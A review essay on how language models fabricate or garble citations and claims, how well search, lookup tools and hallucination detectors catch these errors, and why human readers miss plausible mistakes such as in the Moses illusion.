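Early chatbots had no access to search and often invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics for their study *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Newer models still invent references when they have to rely on memory. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a 2026 test on intensive care for brain injuries, a GPT model invented 27% of its references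 and Grok invented 50%.

Rates of invented references depend heavily on what counts as invented. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models without search and reports "hallucination rates" from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A reference counted as hallucinated unless it scored at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to a database record. Naser also used another model with web search to check 75 references that scored from 65 to 79, and 71 of them were real. Counting every reference in that range as real lowers the overall rate from 42% to 17%, and Haiku 4.5's rate from 56.8% to 22.8%. Only 6% of the references that scored below 80 bore no resemblance to any indexed work. So even without search, many of the errors are distorted versions of real papers.

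The most direct evidence on search comes from medicine. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) tested several models, including GPT-4 with and without search. Models without web access gave a valid web address only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search didn't invent addresses, but nearly half of its responses contained a statement that the cited sources didn't support.

More recent results are consistent with this. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study by Shin and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 reviews on heart disease with web search. The reviews contained 8,050 references, and the share with a problem was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and just over 29% for the other two. Only 0.6% of the problems were nonexistent papers, which is at most about 0.2% of all references. In 77% of the problem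 cases, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that belonged to a different article.

A reference can name the right paper and still give the wrong DOI, so these references are not necessarily real papers cited for claims they never made, as Yesil Science describes them. Pastucha and colleagues found many such DOI errors, often with only the last digit changed. They also compared chatbots with and without search on the same questions. ChatGPT-4.1 with search did best, but only 51% of its references were accurate.

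Search therefore seems to make invented works much rarer, but it is less clear whether it turns them into near misses or simply removes them. Shin and colleagues used newer models than the early tests did, had them write about different subjects, and included no comparison without search. To settle the question, a study would need to run the same model with search on and off and count each kind of error.

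Readers may be better off if made-up references give way to real ones with small errors. A wrong page number is harder to notice than a nonexistent paper, but it does much less damage, because a reader can still find the paper by its title and read it.

Zhao and colleagues found that false references were still rising late in 2025, even though search was already common. More people were using models, and some may have used them without search. The audit counts only nonexistent titles, so it would miss any shift towards real papers cited with wrong details or for claims they don't support.

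### What search-enabled models get wrong

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied near misses in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. All three models could search the web. The task leaves little room for inventing a whole work, so its results can't be compared directly with the early fabrication rates.

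The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every detail. Of all details, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from another paper or version. Readers can see when a detail such as a DOI is missing, so the errors that could mislead them made up about 6% of details. However, the scoring counted an author list as correct if it had the first author's surname right. When the researchers required every surname, the share of correct author lists fell from 91% to 80%.

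Age and popularity mattered most:

| Papers | Details right | Page numbers right |
|---|---|---|
| Widely cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude from the 27.7-point drop between widely cited and recent papers that the models rely on memory even when they search. They think a model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs its details instead of copying them. That is plausible, but the drop could also arise because search engines take time to index new papers. Memory can't explain why GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60% for those from 2025 to 35% for those from 2026, because its training data stopped in October 2024 and included neither group.

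Very few references pointed to the wrong paper altogether. Of the 1,372 references with an error, nearly two thirds had just one or two errors, and only 14 had three or more details taken from another source. The researchers suggest that checking the first author, the year and the journal or conference should catch most references to the wrong paper, but it won't find an isolated error in a page number or DOI.

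### Judging a reference and looking it up

Naser tested how well a classifier could identify unconfirmed references from their text alone, without a database, using 27 features such as title length and number of authors. Given one confirmed and one unconfirmed reference, it rated the unconfirmed one as more suspicious 88% of the time. When tested on references from a model left out of its training, it averaged 83%, ranging from 92% for GPT-4o-mini to 67% for Kimi K2.5. Unconfirmed references named fewer authors, and 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones.

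So the imitations differ measurably from real references, at least for software trained on tens of thousands of examples. But the "unconfirmed" group is mostly references to real papers with some details wrong, so the classifier may be detecting copying errors more than invented references.

Another way to check references without a database is to ask several models the same question. Titles that only one of Naser's models produced matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles that two models produced and 95.6% for those that three or more produced. Repeating the question to a single model also helped. Titles that appeared in only one of three attempts were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared at least twice. Invented titles evidently vary more between answers than real ones do. However, this filter discards real works that only one model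 mentions. The works it keeps are likely to be well known, and the models already tended to cite papers with several times the usual number of citations.

Looking references up works much better. Shin and colleagues had a language model check 270 references step by step. It caught 60 of the 62 that experts had judged problematic and wrongly flagged only 1.4% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 4. Naser's classifier, which uses only surface features, has a d′ of roughly 1.6. The two tests used different references, but one would expect a gap of this size between a plausibility check and a source check.

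A lookup can also repair references. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib, which takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the record the publisher deposited. No language model writes this record, so none can garble it. The model first wrote a reference, then revised it to match the record clibib fetched. This raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right.

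Letting the model call the tool while it was still searching worked less well. For GPT-5 and Claude, the only models that allowed this, the share of correct details rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, and 4.8% of the correct details became wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to separating the search from the revision. Another likely reason is that the two-step version looked up each paper by the address or DOI in the benchmark's own records, while in the other version the model had to find the identifier itself, as would a researcher who has only a title.

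The tool also draws on the service that supplied many of the test's correct answers, which could make it look better than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch checked for this by looking separately at the three fields in which they had cross-checked the answers against other databases. The gain was slightly larger there, so the shared source probably doesn't explain it.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

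This kind of lookup would not catch an accurate reference attached to the wrong claim, like the misgrounded citations in the legal research tools. Zhao and colleagues believe this problem is more common than citations of nonexistent works, and harder to detect.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes SourceCheckup, a system developed at Stanford to check whether the sources cited in medical answers support them. It generates medical questions, splits a model's response into individual statements and uses a language model to check each statement against the cited sources. Its judgements agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, which is good enough to reveal large problems but too rough to settle individual cases.

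*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources didn't support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

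An unsupported statement can still be true, so these percentages aren't rates of medical error. But Liang, Sheffield and colleagues point out in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026) that missing support makes medical answers hard to audit, even when the model scores well on clinical tasks.

Nearly half of GPT-4o's responses were not fully supported, which is close to the bottom of the range for all seven models, so the results do not suggest that search made support worse. Search seems to have removed the errors a reader could catch by clicking a link, but left many that can be caught only by reading the page. The remaining errors also seem to cluster in the same responses. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of responses with five statements would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's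 responses were. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the others in the same response.

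## Can software detect a fabrication that resembles the truth?

A title search can't verify most claims in a business report or a medical answer, so researchers have built detectors that look for other signs of fabrication. Most rely on one of four signals, and some of these signals weaken much more than others when a fabrication fits its context.

### Four signals

The simplest detectors measure *semantic similarity*. They turn the answer and the source document into embeddings and flag the answer if the two are too far apart. They would easily catch a paragraph about football in the summary of an annual report.

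*Entailment* detectors use a model that predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "Revenue was USD 2.9 billion" implies "Revenue was below USD 3 billion" and contradicts "Revenue was USD 3.3 billion". The detector flags an answer that the source doesn't imply.

Other detectors ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree, on the theory that a model that is guessing will give a different answer each time.

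The last family of methods uses the model's *internal states*, the numbers it computes while it writes. Researchers record these numbers for many right and wrong answers and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to separate the two groups. People who use a commercial model online usually can't do this, because the company doesn't expose the internal states.

The semantic entropy method of Farquhar and colleagues belongs to the disagreement family. It puts two sampled answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "USD 3.3 billion" and "3,300 million dollars" count as one answer. The entropy is then

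SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group serves as an estimate. Suppose a model gives a company's revenue as 3.3 billion in six samples out of ten, 3.1 billion in three and 2.9 billion in one. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten different answers would give 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, whether or not they are correct.

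Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of question sets and models from 2023. Given one wrong and one right answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that treated every wording as a separate answer. (This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.) The method sometimes puts compatible answers in different groups and wrongly flags them, as it did when a model dated the launch of a British television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in the others.

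### What a good fit does to each signal

Fabrications that resemble the truth weaken similarity scores more than other detection methods, because an embedding mostly captures topic, vocabulary and sentence structure. Changing 2.9 billion to 3.3 billion alters none of these. When Wang and colleagues tested similarity scores on scientific text, wrong statements that reversed the facts still scored above 0.85.

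An entailment model should still detect a plausible fabrication if it has the source, because 3.3 billion contradicts 2.9 billion even when both figures look ordinary. Without the source, the model can only test whether the answer suits the question, and a fabrication calibrated to the context will pass that test.

A plausible fabrication can still vary from sample to sample. Suppose a model has learned the true range of growth rates in an industry but has no information about one particular company, so it draws that company's growth rate at random from the range. A reader who judges by plausibility can't tell this figure from a true one, because the likelihood ratio is 1. But ten samples will give several different growth rates, and the entropy will be high. Disagreement fails as a signal when the model gives the same typical value in every sample, as Li and Liu's finance models might have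 done with their stock figures.

Probes don't read the text at all, so a plausible wording can't fool them directly. Their difficulties lie elsewhere.

### When realistic errors replace crude ones

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) measured how much worse detectors that compare an answer with its source perform when errors are realistic. (The title is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' use of the same phrase.) The detector combined embedding similarity, entailment and a token-by-token comparison. Sinha took up to about 600 known errors from each test set and chose the threshold that 95% of them exceeded. If new errors resemble the known ones, the detector will catch about 95% of those too, so any weakness will appear as false alarms.

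| Test set | Where the errors came from | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions on the same topic | 96% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries by six models | 95% | 88% |
| HaluEval | False answers that ChatGPT wrote on request | 95% | 100% |

This detector flagged every correct answer on HaluEval, which makes it useless, but a developer who tested it only on swapped answers would think it nearly perfect.

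Some of these rates are more reliable than others. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contained errors, so the 50% rate is based on only about 19 correct texts. Sinha counts HaluEval's hallucinations as "real", but ChatGPT produced them on request. RAGTruth is better evidence because its models made mistakes without being asked to, and the detector did almost as badly there.

On HaluEval, at a looser setting, the detector flagged 81% of the false answers and 90% of the correct ones. A detector that guessed at random would flag both equally often, so the two groups probably differ in something besides truth, perhaps length or style.

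The information needed to outperform embeddings was available. When GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, judged HaluEval answers, it caught 67% of the errors and flagged only 7% of the correct answers, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch the same share of errors would flag about 78% of the correct answers. A combination of stronger entailment models performed between the two, catching 93% of the errors and flagging 57% of the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini still missed a third of the errors, so it does not solve the problem.

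### Closeness to the true answer

Marín also used HaluEval, but found its false answers easier to detect than ones that a person without expert knowledge had made up from memory. For each question, an embedding model compared a true and a false answer, and Marín counted the error as detected if the true answer lay closer to the question. Guessing would succeed half the time. Four embedding models succeeded on 88% to 97% of HaluEval pairs, but on only 69% to 78% of the 212 pairs with human-written false answers.

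The conflict with Sinha's result is smaller than it looks, because choosing between a true and a fabricated answer to the same question is much easier than finding one threshold that works for all questions. That choice also doesn't arise in practice, since anyone who had the true answer wouldn't need a detector.

Marín thinks the gap exists because a model told to write something false leaves traces of the instruction in its text. His own control experiment counts against this. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions, and the embedding models detected 73% to 76% of them, about the same share as for the human-written false answers. Closeness to the truth fits the results better. Depending on the embedding model, the average similarity between true and false answers was 0.10 to 0.78 on HaluEval, 0.72 to 0.92 for the human-written answers and 0.86 to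 0.96 for Claude's. But closeness can't fully explain the results, because Claude's answers were closer to the truth than the human-written ones and no harder to detect.

The detection rate depended heavily on the subject. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the volunteer described the repair of misfolded proteins, which brought in vocabulary from a neighbouring field. In subjects like this, the detection rate was 88%. When asked what the GROUP BY command does in a database, the volunteer described splitting a query across several machines. The answer had the same structure as a correct one but the wrong content. In subjects where answers follow templates like this, detection fell to 57%, not far above guessing. Financial summaries also follow templates, so the lower rate is the more worrying result for them, though it comes from one English-speaking volunteer.

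An entailment model without a source did no better than embeddings on the human inventions, at 57.5%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it did worse than guessing, rating the false answer above the true one about 69% of the time. Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers in that set tend to be long and hedged while the misconceptions are short and confident.

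*MedHallu* tests closeness to the truth more directly. Each of its 10,000 medical questions has a true answer and a false one written by a Qwen model. For part of the analysis, the researchers generated 50 false answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and checked which groups fooled other models into preferring them to the truth. Groups that fooled the models had an average embedding similarity of 0.715 to the true answer, compared with 0.696 for groups that didn't. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but it is so small that embedding similarity would be a poor guide to which errors go undetected.

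*MedHallu* also contains little fabrication in the sense used here. In 76% of its false answers, the mistake is a misreading of the question, and only 0.5% contain invented evidence. A small Qwen model detected invented evidence most often (77%) and incomplete answers least often (54%), but this may not mean that plausible fabrications are easy to detect. The published example of invented evidence is a "quantum-guided" knee operation with a 99.7% success rate and grafts infused with gold, which few people would find plausible. The example of an incomplete answer, that penicillin kills bacteria, is true.

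### Judging without a source

A language model that judges an answer without any documents has to rely on what it learned in training. Wang and colleagues tested this with errors that blended almost perfectly into the text. They took 1,001 answers from a strictly moderated science forum and had a model reverse a statement or swap a term in each, such as replacing "your DNA" with "your RNA" in an account of how cells copy themselves. People then checked that every altered answer was coherent, relevant and false.

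When GPT-4o judged one answer at a time, it was right 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers it flagged, was also 0.67. Accuracy is more informative here because a judge that flagged every answer would get an F1 score of about 0.67 on a test where half the answers are wrong.

When GPT-4o saw the original and the altered answer side by side, its F1 fell to 0.53 and its accuracy to 60%. This is odd, because the two texts differ only where the researchers changed them, which should narrow the search. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing is harder than judging separately, but accuracy fell for only six of the nine models. It rose for the other three, including Gemma 3 12B, which went from 65% to 71%.

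Judges that detect an error often can't locate it. GPT-4o located the swapped term in 47% of cases and supplied the right replacement in 28%. When the openly available models chose the wrong location, about 61% of their choices were unrelated to the actual error. They tended to pick prominent scientific terms. Asking the models to reason step by step usually lowered their scores, which suggests that their errors came more from missing knowledge than from carelessness. All of these models are now old, and stronger ones would probably do better because they know more science, but that wouldn't help them check what one company earned last year.

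A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector that sees true statements one after another and can check whether the language model could produce a given statement. The detector succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement. The paper proves that a detector can succeed only if it could also work out, from true statements alone, exactly which statements are true. Mathematicians have known since 1980 that this is impossible in most cases.

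Suppose, for example, that the statements are whole numbers, and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown limit. After seeing every number from 1 to 100 as a true example, the detector still can't determine whether 101 is false or hasn't come up yet. Similarly, however many genuine revenue figures it sees, it can't determine from them that another ordinary-looking figure is invented.

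Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection always becomes possible eventually if someone also supplies false statements labelled as false, but they don't say how long this takes. Both theorems concern whether a model ever errs, not whether a particular claim is wrong, so we can't infer much from them about how well a detector will do on a given summary. The impossibility result also doesn't apply to a detector that can read the annual report.

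### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

Detectors based on disagreement or stated doubt work only if the model wavers. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found that a false passage can easily stop it from wavering. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. Three small models then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one.

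The correct passages made the models more accurate and more confident. With the false passages, the models answered most questions wrongly in nearly every sample. On questions they usually got right unaided, they were at least as confident in the new wrong answer as in the right one. Zhou and colleagues plot the uncertainty of only the most confident tokens in each answer, so the models may still have been uncertain about other tokens. But a detector that looks for disagreement between samples will find little if all 15 follow the same false passage. An entailment detector that checks the answer against that passage will approve it, because the passage supports the answer.

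Kim and colleagues compared 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors, using two small models that answered factual questions without documents. They sorted the errors into semantic illusions, expressed uncertainty and what they call confabulations, which are easier to follow here as "persistent errors" because they survive every rephrasing. Twelve of the methods fall into groups with distinct results:

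| What the methods use | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt expressed in words | VUF, UQ Heads | Best at detecting expressed uncertainty, worst at detecting persistent errors |
| Internal states | UQ Heads, SenD, IRIS, Attention Sink | Best of the uncertainty signals at detecting persistent errors |
| Disagreement between samples | SelfCheckGPT, SCH, IRIS | Best of the uncertainty signals at correcting semantic illusions |
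| Changes to how the model generates its answer | NoVo, ActLCD | Detect many errors, correct few |
| Outside knowledge | DRAG, HEB, CS | Correct about 20% of persistent errors, where the methods without outside knowledge correct almost none |

A false figure that a model repeats however the question is phrased would be a persistent error. Comparing the model's answers for disagreement is nearly useless for detecting it, so if no source is available, the only remaining option is to examine the model's internal states.

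In Kim and colleagues' study, detectors based on uncertainty missed about 35% of all errors under both of the researchers' classifications, when each type of error is weighted by how common it was. Their miss rate for persistent errors, however, rose from 34% to 50% when the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". The researchers used this instruction only to classify the errors, and the detectors never saw it. It moved most of the persistent errors into the category of expressed uncertainty, cutting their share of all errors from 36% to 4%. The 50% therefore describes a small group of especially persistent errors.

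### Do probes recognise errors or datasets?

Probes seem the most promising way to detect persistent errors, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests they usually beat simpler uncertainty scores. For Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC rose from 0.55 with token probabilities to 0.73 with a probe on questions about misconceptions, but only from 0.81 to 0.82 on trivia questions. Neither question set contained the planted false passages, so the comparison doesn't show that a probe would catch the confident errors those passages caused.

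*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt. RAGTruth mixes three tasks with very different error rates. Llama 2 7B made errors in 86% of its descriptions of structured data, but in only about half of its answers and summaries. The researchers wrote a detector that flags every description of structured data and nothing else, and it scored an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on internal states, scored 0.73 to 0.75, and SAPLMA, another such detector, scored 0.70.

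The good scores may therefore come mostly from recognising the task, which a simple probe could do perfectly from the format of the prompt. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on a different question set, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. An excellent published score would not assure a bank that a detector worked on the bank's own documents.

### Training a detector on the field

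The obvious response is to train the detector on the bank's own field, which Chundru and Biswas (2026) tried for biomedicine in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They first trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on 21,000 HaluEval examples, where it reached an AUROC of 0.98. The same detector scored 0.52 on scientific claims paired with evidence that either supported or contradicted them, and it flagged nearly every claim as false.

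They then trained detectors on 484 of the scientific claims. PubMedBERT, a model already trained on biomedical papers, reached an AUROC of 0.81 and was right 76% of the time. DeBERTa, which lacked that training, was right 60% of the time, less than the 65% it would have got by approving every claim. The biomedical training evidently helped, but the test contained only 106 claims. The detectors were given the evidence, so their remaining mistakes came from misinterpreting it.

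This appears to contradict *MedHallu*, where models with medical training did worse than general ones. The medical models there were general chatbots trained further on medicine but not on detection, whereas PubMedBERT was trained on the task it was tested on.

### What the source adds, and what it doesn't

*MedHallu* tested every judge twice, once with only the question and answer and once with the relevant medical text added. GPT-4o's F1 scores show how much the text helped. "Hard" answers are those that fooled all three screening models, so lower scores on them are partly due to how they were selected.

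| False answers | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Hard | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The source helped most on the hard answers, as one would expect if judges without it rely on plausibility. Smaller general-purpose models gained even more, with their average across all answers rising from 0.53 to 0.78. The medical models' average rose only from 0.52 to 0.66, with large differences between models.

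Letting judges answer "not sure" is an easier remedy. When GPT-4o judged without the source, this option raised its overall F1 from 0.74 to 0.80, but it gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers, so somebody would have to check the rest.

A detector that is given the source doesn't necessarily use it. Chundru and Biswas removed the documents from their HaluEval test and ran the same detector again. On summaries, its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73, so it had been comparing the summary with the text. On question answering, its F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They suggest that the false answers contain implausible names and numbers. If so, the detector is judging plausibility without needing the source. It may instead have learned the style ChatGPT uses when asked to write falsehoods. Either way, the question-answering score is little evidence that the detector can catch fabrications that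 fit their context.

The embedding detectors in Sinha's experiment also had the source, but failed because they compared topics instead of claims. A detector can therefore miss a plausible fabrication because it has no source, because it has one but doesn't check the text closely against it, or because the source itself is wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Better judges address the second problem and, to the extent that they have more knowledge, some of the first.

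### Newer judges

*Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, suggests how much judges have improved. Each of its 1,951 examples pairs a correct completion of a piece of code with a fabricated one, and the researchers ran the code to confirm which was which. GPT-4o-mini judged both completions correctly in 52% of cases, GPT-5.2-Codex in 88% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 92%. Opus accepted about 98% of the correct completions and missed about 6% of the fabricated ones.

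Opus scored 98% when the fabrication was a variable that the program never defined, but 83% when it was an import, a line that loads outside code. GPT-5.2-Codex had a similar gap of 21 points. Imports are probably harder because the judge again lacks the source it needs to check the claim. It can spot an undefined variable by reading the surrounding program, but the program doesn't show whether an outside library contains a certain function.

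Code is also unusual in that a computer can check whether an answer is right. For prose, the benchmark labels can themselves be wrong. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers by small models. Their seven judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All the automatic methods agreed with the human annotator substantially less than a second human did. Judges told to flag anything that the short reference answer didn't support tended to flag true additional details as errors, and more capable judges weren't necessarily less prone to this. For most combinations of judge and answering model, telling the judge to flag only false statements brought its labels closer to the human ones.

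Scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable either. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that benchmarks differ in whether the errors arose naturally or were produced on request, in what counts as an error, and in whether the detector has to judge a whole answer or mark the faulty words. In one of their illustrations, the same marked passage scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the unit and the scoring rule. So the gap between 92% for Opus on code and 67% for GPT-4o on science doesn't measure progress from one model to the other.

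The labels used to evaluate detectors can mark context-calibrated fabrications as correct. Valjakka and colleagues list several well-known detection studies that counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is "The drug targets KRAS G12C" and the model writes "The drug targets KRAS G12D", four of the five words match, so the overlap is 0.8. The rule would label the wrong answer correct, and a detector that flagged it would be penalized for a false alarm.

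## Why do readers miss plausible errors?

Detectors leave many errors for people to catch, and people overlooked plausible errors long before language models wrote any. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson tested a puzzle about Moses and the ark, in which people miss the wrong name even though they know it should be Noah. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of research on this *Moses illusion*. People fell for it 52% of the time in Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, but that figure is based on only four questions. When the researchers turned the questions into statements that people had to judge true or false, the rate dropped to 27%. Most of the later rates in Büttner's table are between 10% and 45%.

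Readers miss more wrong names when they resemble the right ones. In a 1990 experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, readers missed 29% of closely related names and 16% of loosely related ones. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues found a wider gap in 1997, about 25% against 10%. Wrong names are even harder to notice when they also sound like the right ones. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, by Shafto and MacKay (2000), includes questions such as what Louis Armstrong said when he first stepped onto the moon. In one of their experiments, people responded correctly to 91% of questions with an unrelated name, 70% with a name similar in meaning, and 51% with a name similar in both meaning and sound. The researchers didn't check whether participants knew the right names, so some of these mistakes may be due to ignorance.

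Whether readers notice an error also depends on the rest of the sentence. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Depending on the wording, 73% to 93% noticed that survivors shouldn't be buried when the crash involved a bicycle, but only 26% to 46% did when it involved a plane. The error is the same in both versions, but burial fits a plane crash better, presumably because people expect plane crashes to be fatal.

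Readers can also learn to accept an error. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) had people memorise word pairs that linked something in a sentence to the wrong name. Afterwards, they missed 32% of the loosely related wrong names, compared with 17% without this training. Loosely related names had become about as hard to notice as closely related ones. Readers who repeatedly see the same false figure in AI-written reports might get used to it in the same way, although seeing a figure repeatedly is very different from memorising word pairs.

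### Knowing the fact isn't enough

*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes how earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit ruled out the obvious explanations for why people don't use what they know.

People were faster and more accurate when researchers told them to ignore the errors than when they were told to report them. This suggests that they don't notice the mistake and politely answer the question the speaker meant to ask, because then they should find errors harder to ignore than to report. They also don't seem to skip the wrong word, since they spent, if anything, longer on it when they missed the mistake than when they caught it.

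The last explanation to fail was that people recall the fact without the detail that would expose the mistake. Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts just before the test. Studying made them faster and more knowledgeable, but in two of the experiments it only cut the share of errors they missed from 35% to 31%, which the researchers didn't consider a real improvement.

The remaining explanation was *partial matching*, the idea that people compare the words of a question with what they remember and stop once the overlap is good enough. Moses passes for Noah because both are biblical figures, whereas Nixon would not.

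If people read AI-written reports this way, an analyst who knows that a company's revenue was 2.9 billion might still miss the error when a report gives it as 3.3 billion. The wrong figure is about the right size, has the right unit, and appears where a revenue figure should. Knowing the true value would help only if something made the analyst compare the two.

Expertise may still offer some protection. Hannon and Daneman (2001) found that people who could access their knowledge more readily were better at catching wrong words closely related to the right ones. When the rest of the sentence strongly supported the wrong word, working memory better predicted who would catch it. But the study compared ordinary readers, so it doesn't show how much expertise would help a specialist.

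### More perceptive or only more suspicious?

Kamas and colleagues were the first to apply signal detection theory to the illusion. Before the test, their participants studied sentences such as "NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark", with the name, the answer or nothing in capitals. They missed 24% of the errors when the name had been in capitals and 33% when the answer had been.

Kamas and colleagues conclude that studying the name in capitals made people readier to call a question faulty, but no better at telling which ones were. Participants who had studied the name also rejected slightly more of the sound questions, 4% instead of 3%. From these rates, d′, which measures how well people tell faulty questions from sound ones, is about 2.4 after studying the name and 2.2 after studying the answer. The criterion c, which is lower when people are readier to call a question faulty,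 is 0.54 after studying the name and 0.77 after studying the answer.

I find this suggestive but not convincing. Neither the difference in sensitivity nor the difference in bias (p < 0.09) was statistically significant. With 27 participants, the extra false alarms amount to about three answers.

In the later experiments in the series, however, people missed fewer errors when the researchers put the suspicious name in capitals in the test question itself (27% instead of 32% in one version). Büttner records a gain in sensitivity there as well as a change in bias. Asking people beforehand about a difference between the right and wrong names cut the misses from 42% to 30%. General instructions to be careful also helped. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues' participants missed 18% of errors when the instructions stressed accuracy and 33% when they gave accuracy and speed equal weight. Büttner's table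 doesn't list false alarms for that experiment, so its participants may only have become more suspicious.

### When errors are rare

A checker who rarely encounters errors has good reason to become less suspicious. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Signal detection theory shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a checker wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If p is the share of claims that are false, the best criterion is

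c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

When half of all claims are false, c is zero. As errors get rarer, c rises, and the checker needs stronger evidence of an error before flagging a claim. The table shows the result for a checker whose d′ stays at 2.

| False claims per 100 | False claims missed | True claims flagged | False claims surviving per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 16% | 7.9 |
| 10 | 54% | 1.8% | 5.4 |
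| 1 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.9 |

If grounding cut a model's fabrications from 10 per 100 claims to 1, this checker's detection rate would fall from 46% to 10%, even though the checker is just as skilled and the errors are no more plausible. Undetected errors would fall sixfold instead of tenfold, so in this example the reader is still much better off, but the lower detection rate offsets part of the benefit. Real readers don't do this calculation, and they may overreact to a run of correct answers.

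The best criterion also depends on the stakes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, notes that changing the payoffs in experiments with people shifts their criterion but not their underlying ability. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the checker in the second row should be as suspicious as the one in the first, and would again miss only 16% of errors.

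In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted an answer completely "if it's ok to be wrong" and 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. After learning about false output, 49% said their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. The survey covered attitudes and didn't test whether the more distrustful users caught more errors.

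### Scientists reading about their own papers

If knowledge protects readers, scientists should be especially good at catching errors about their own work. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists through NASA's Langley Research Center, all with at least ten years of research experience. Each scientist chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. A retrieval system using Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, answered the questions.

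The scientists first thought aloud as they read the answers and pointed out whatever seemed wrong. Then they assessed the answers again using a list of 34 questions about particular kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Experts who mentioned it unprompted | More experts with the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |
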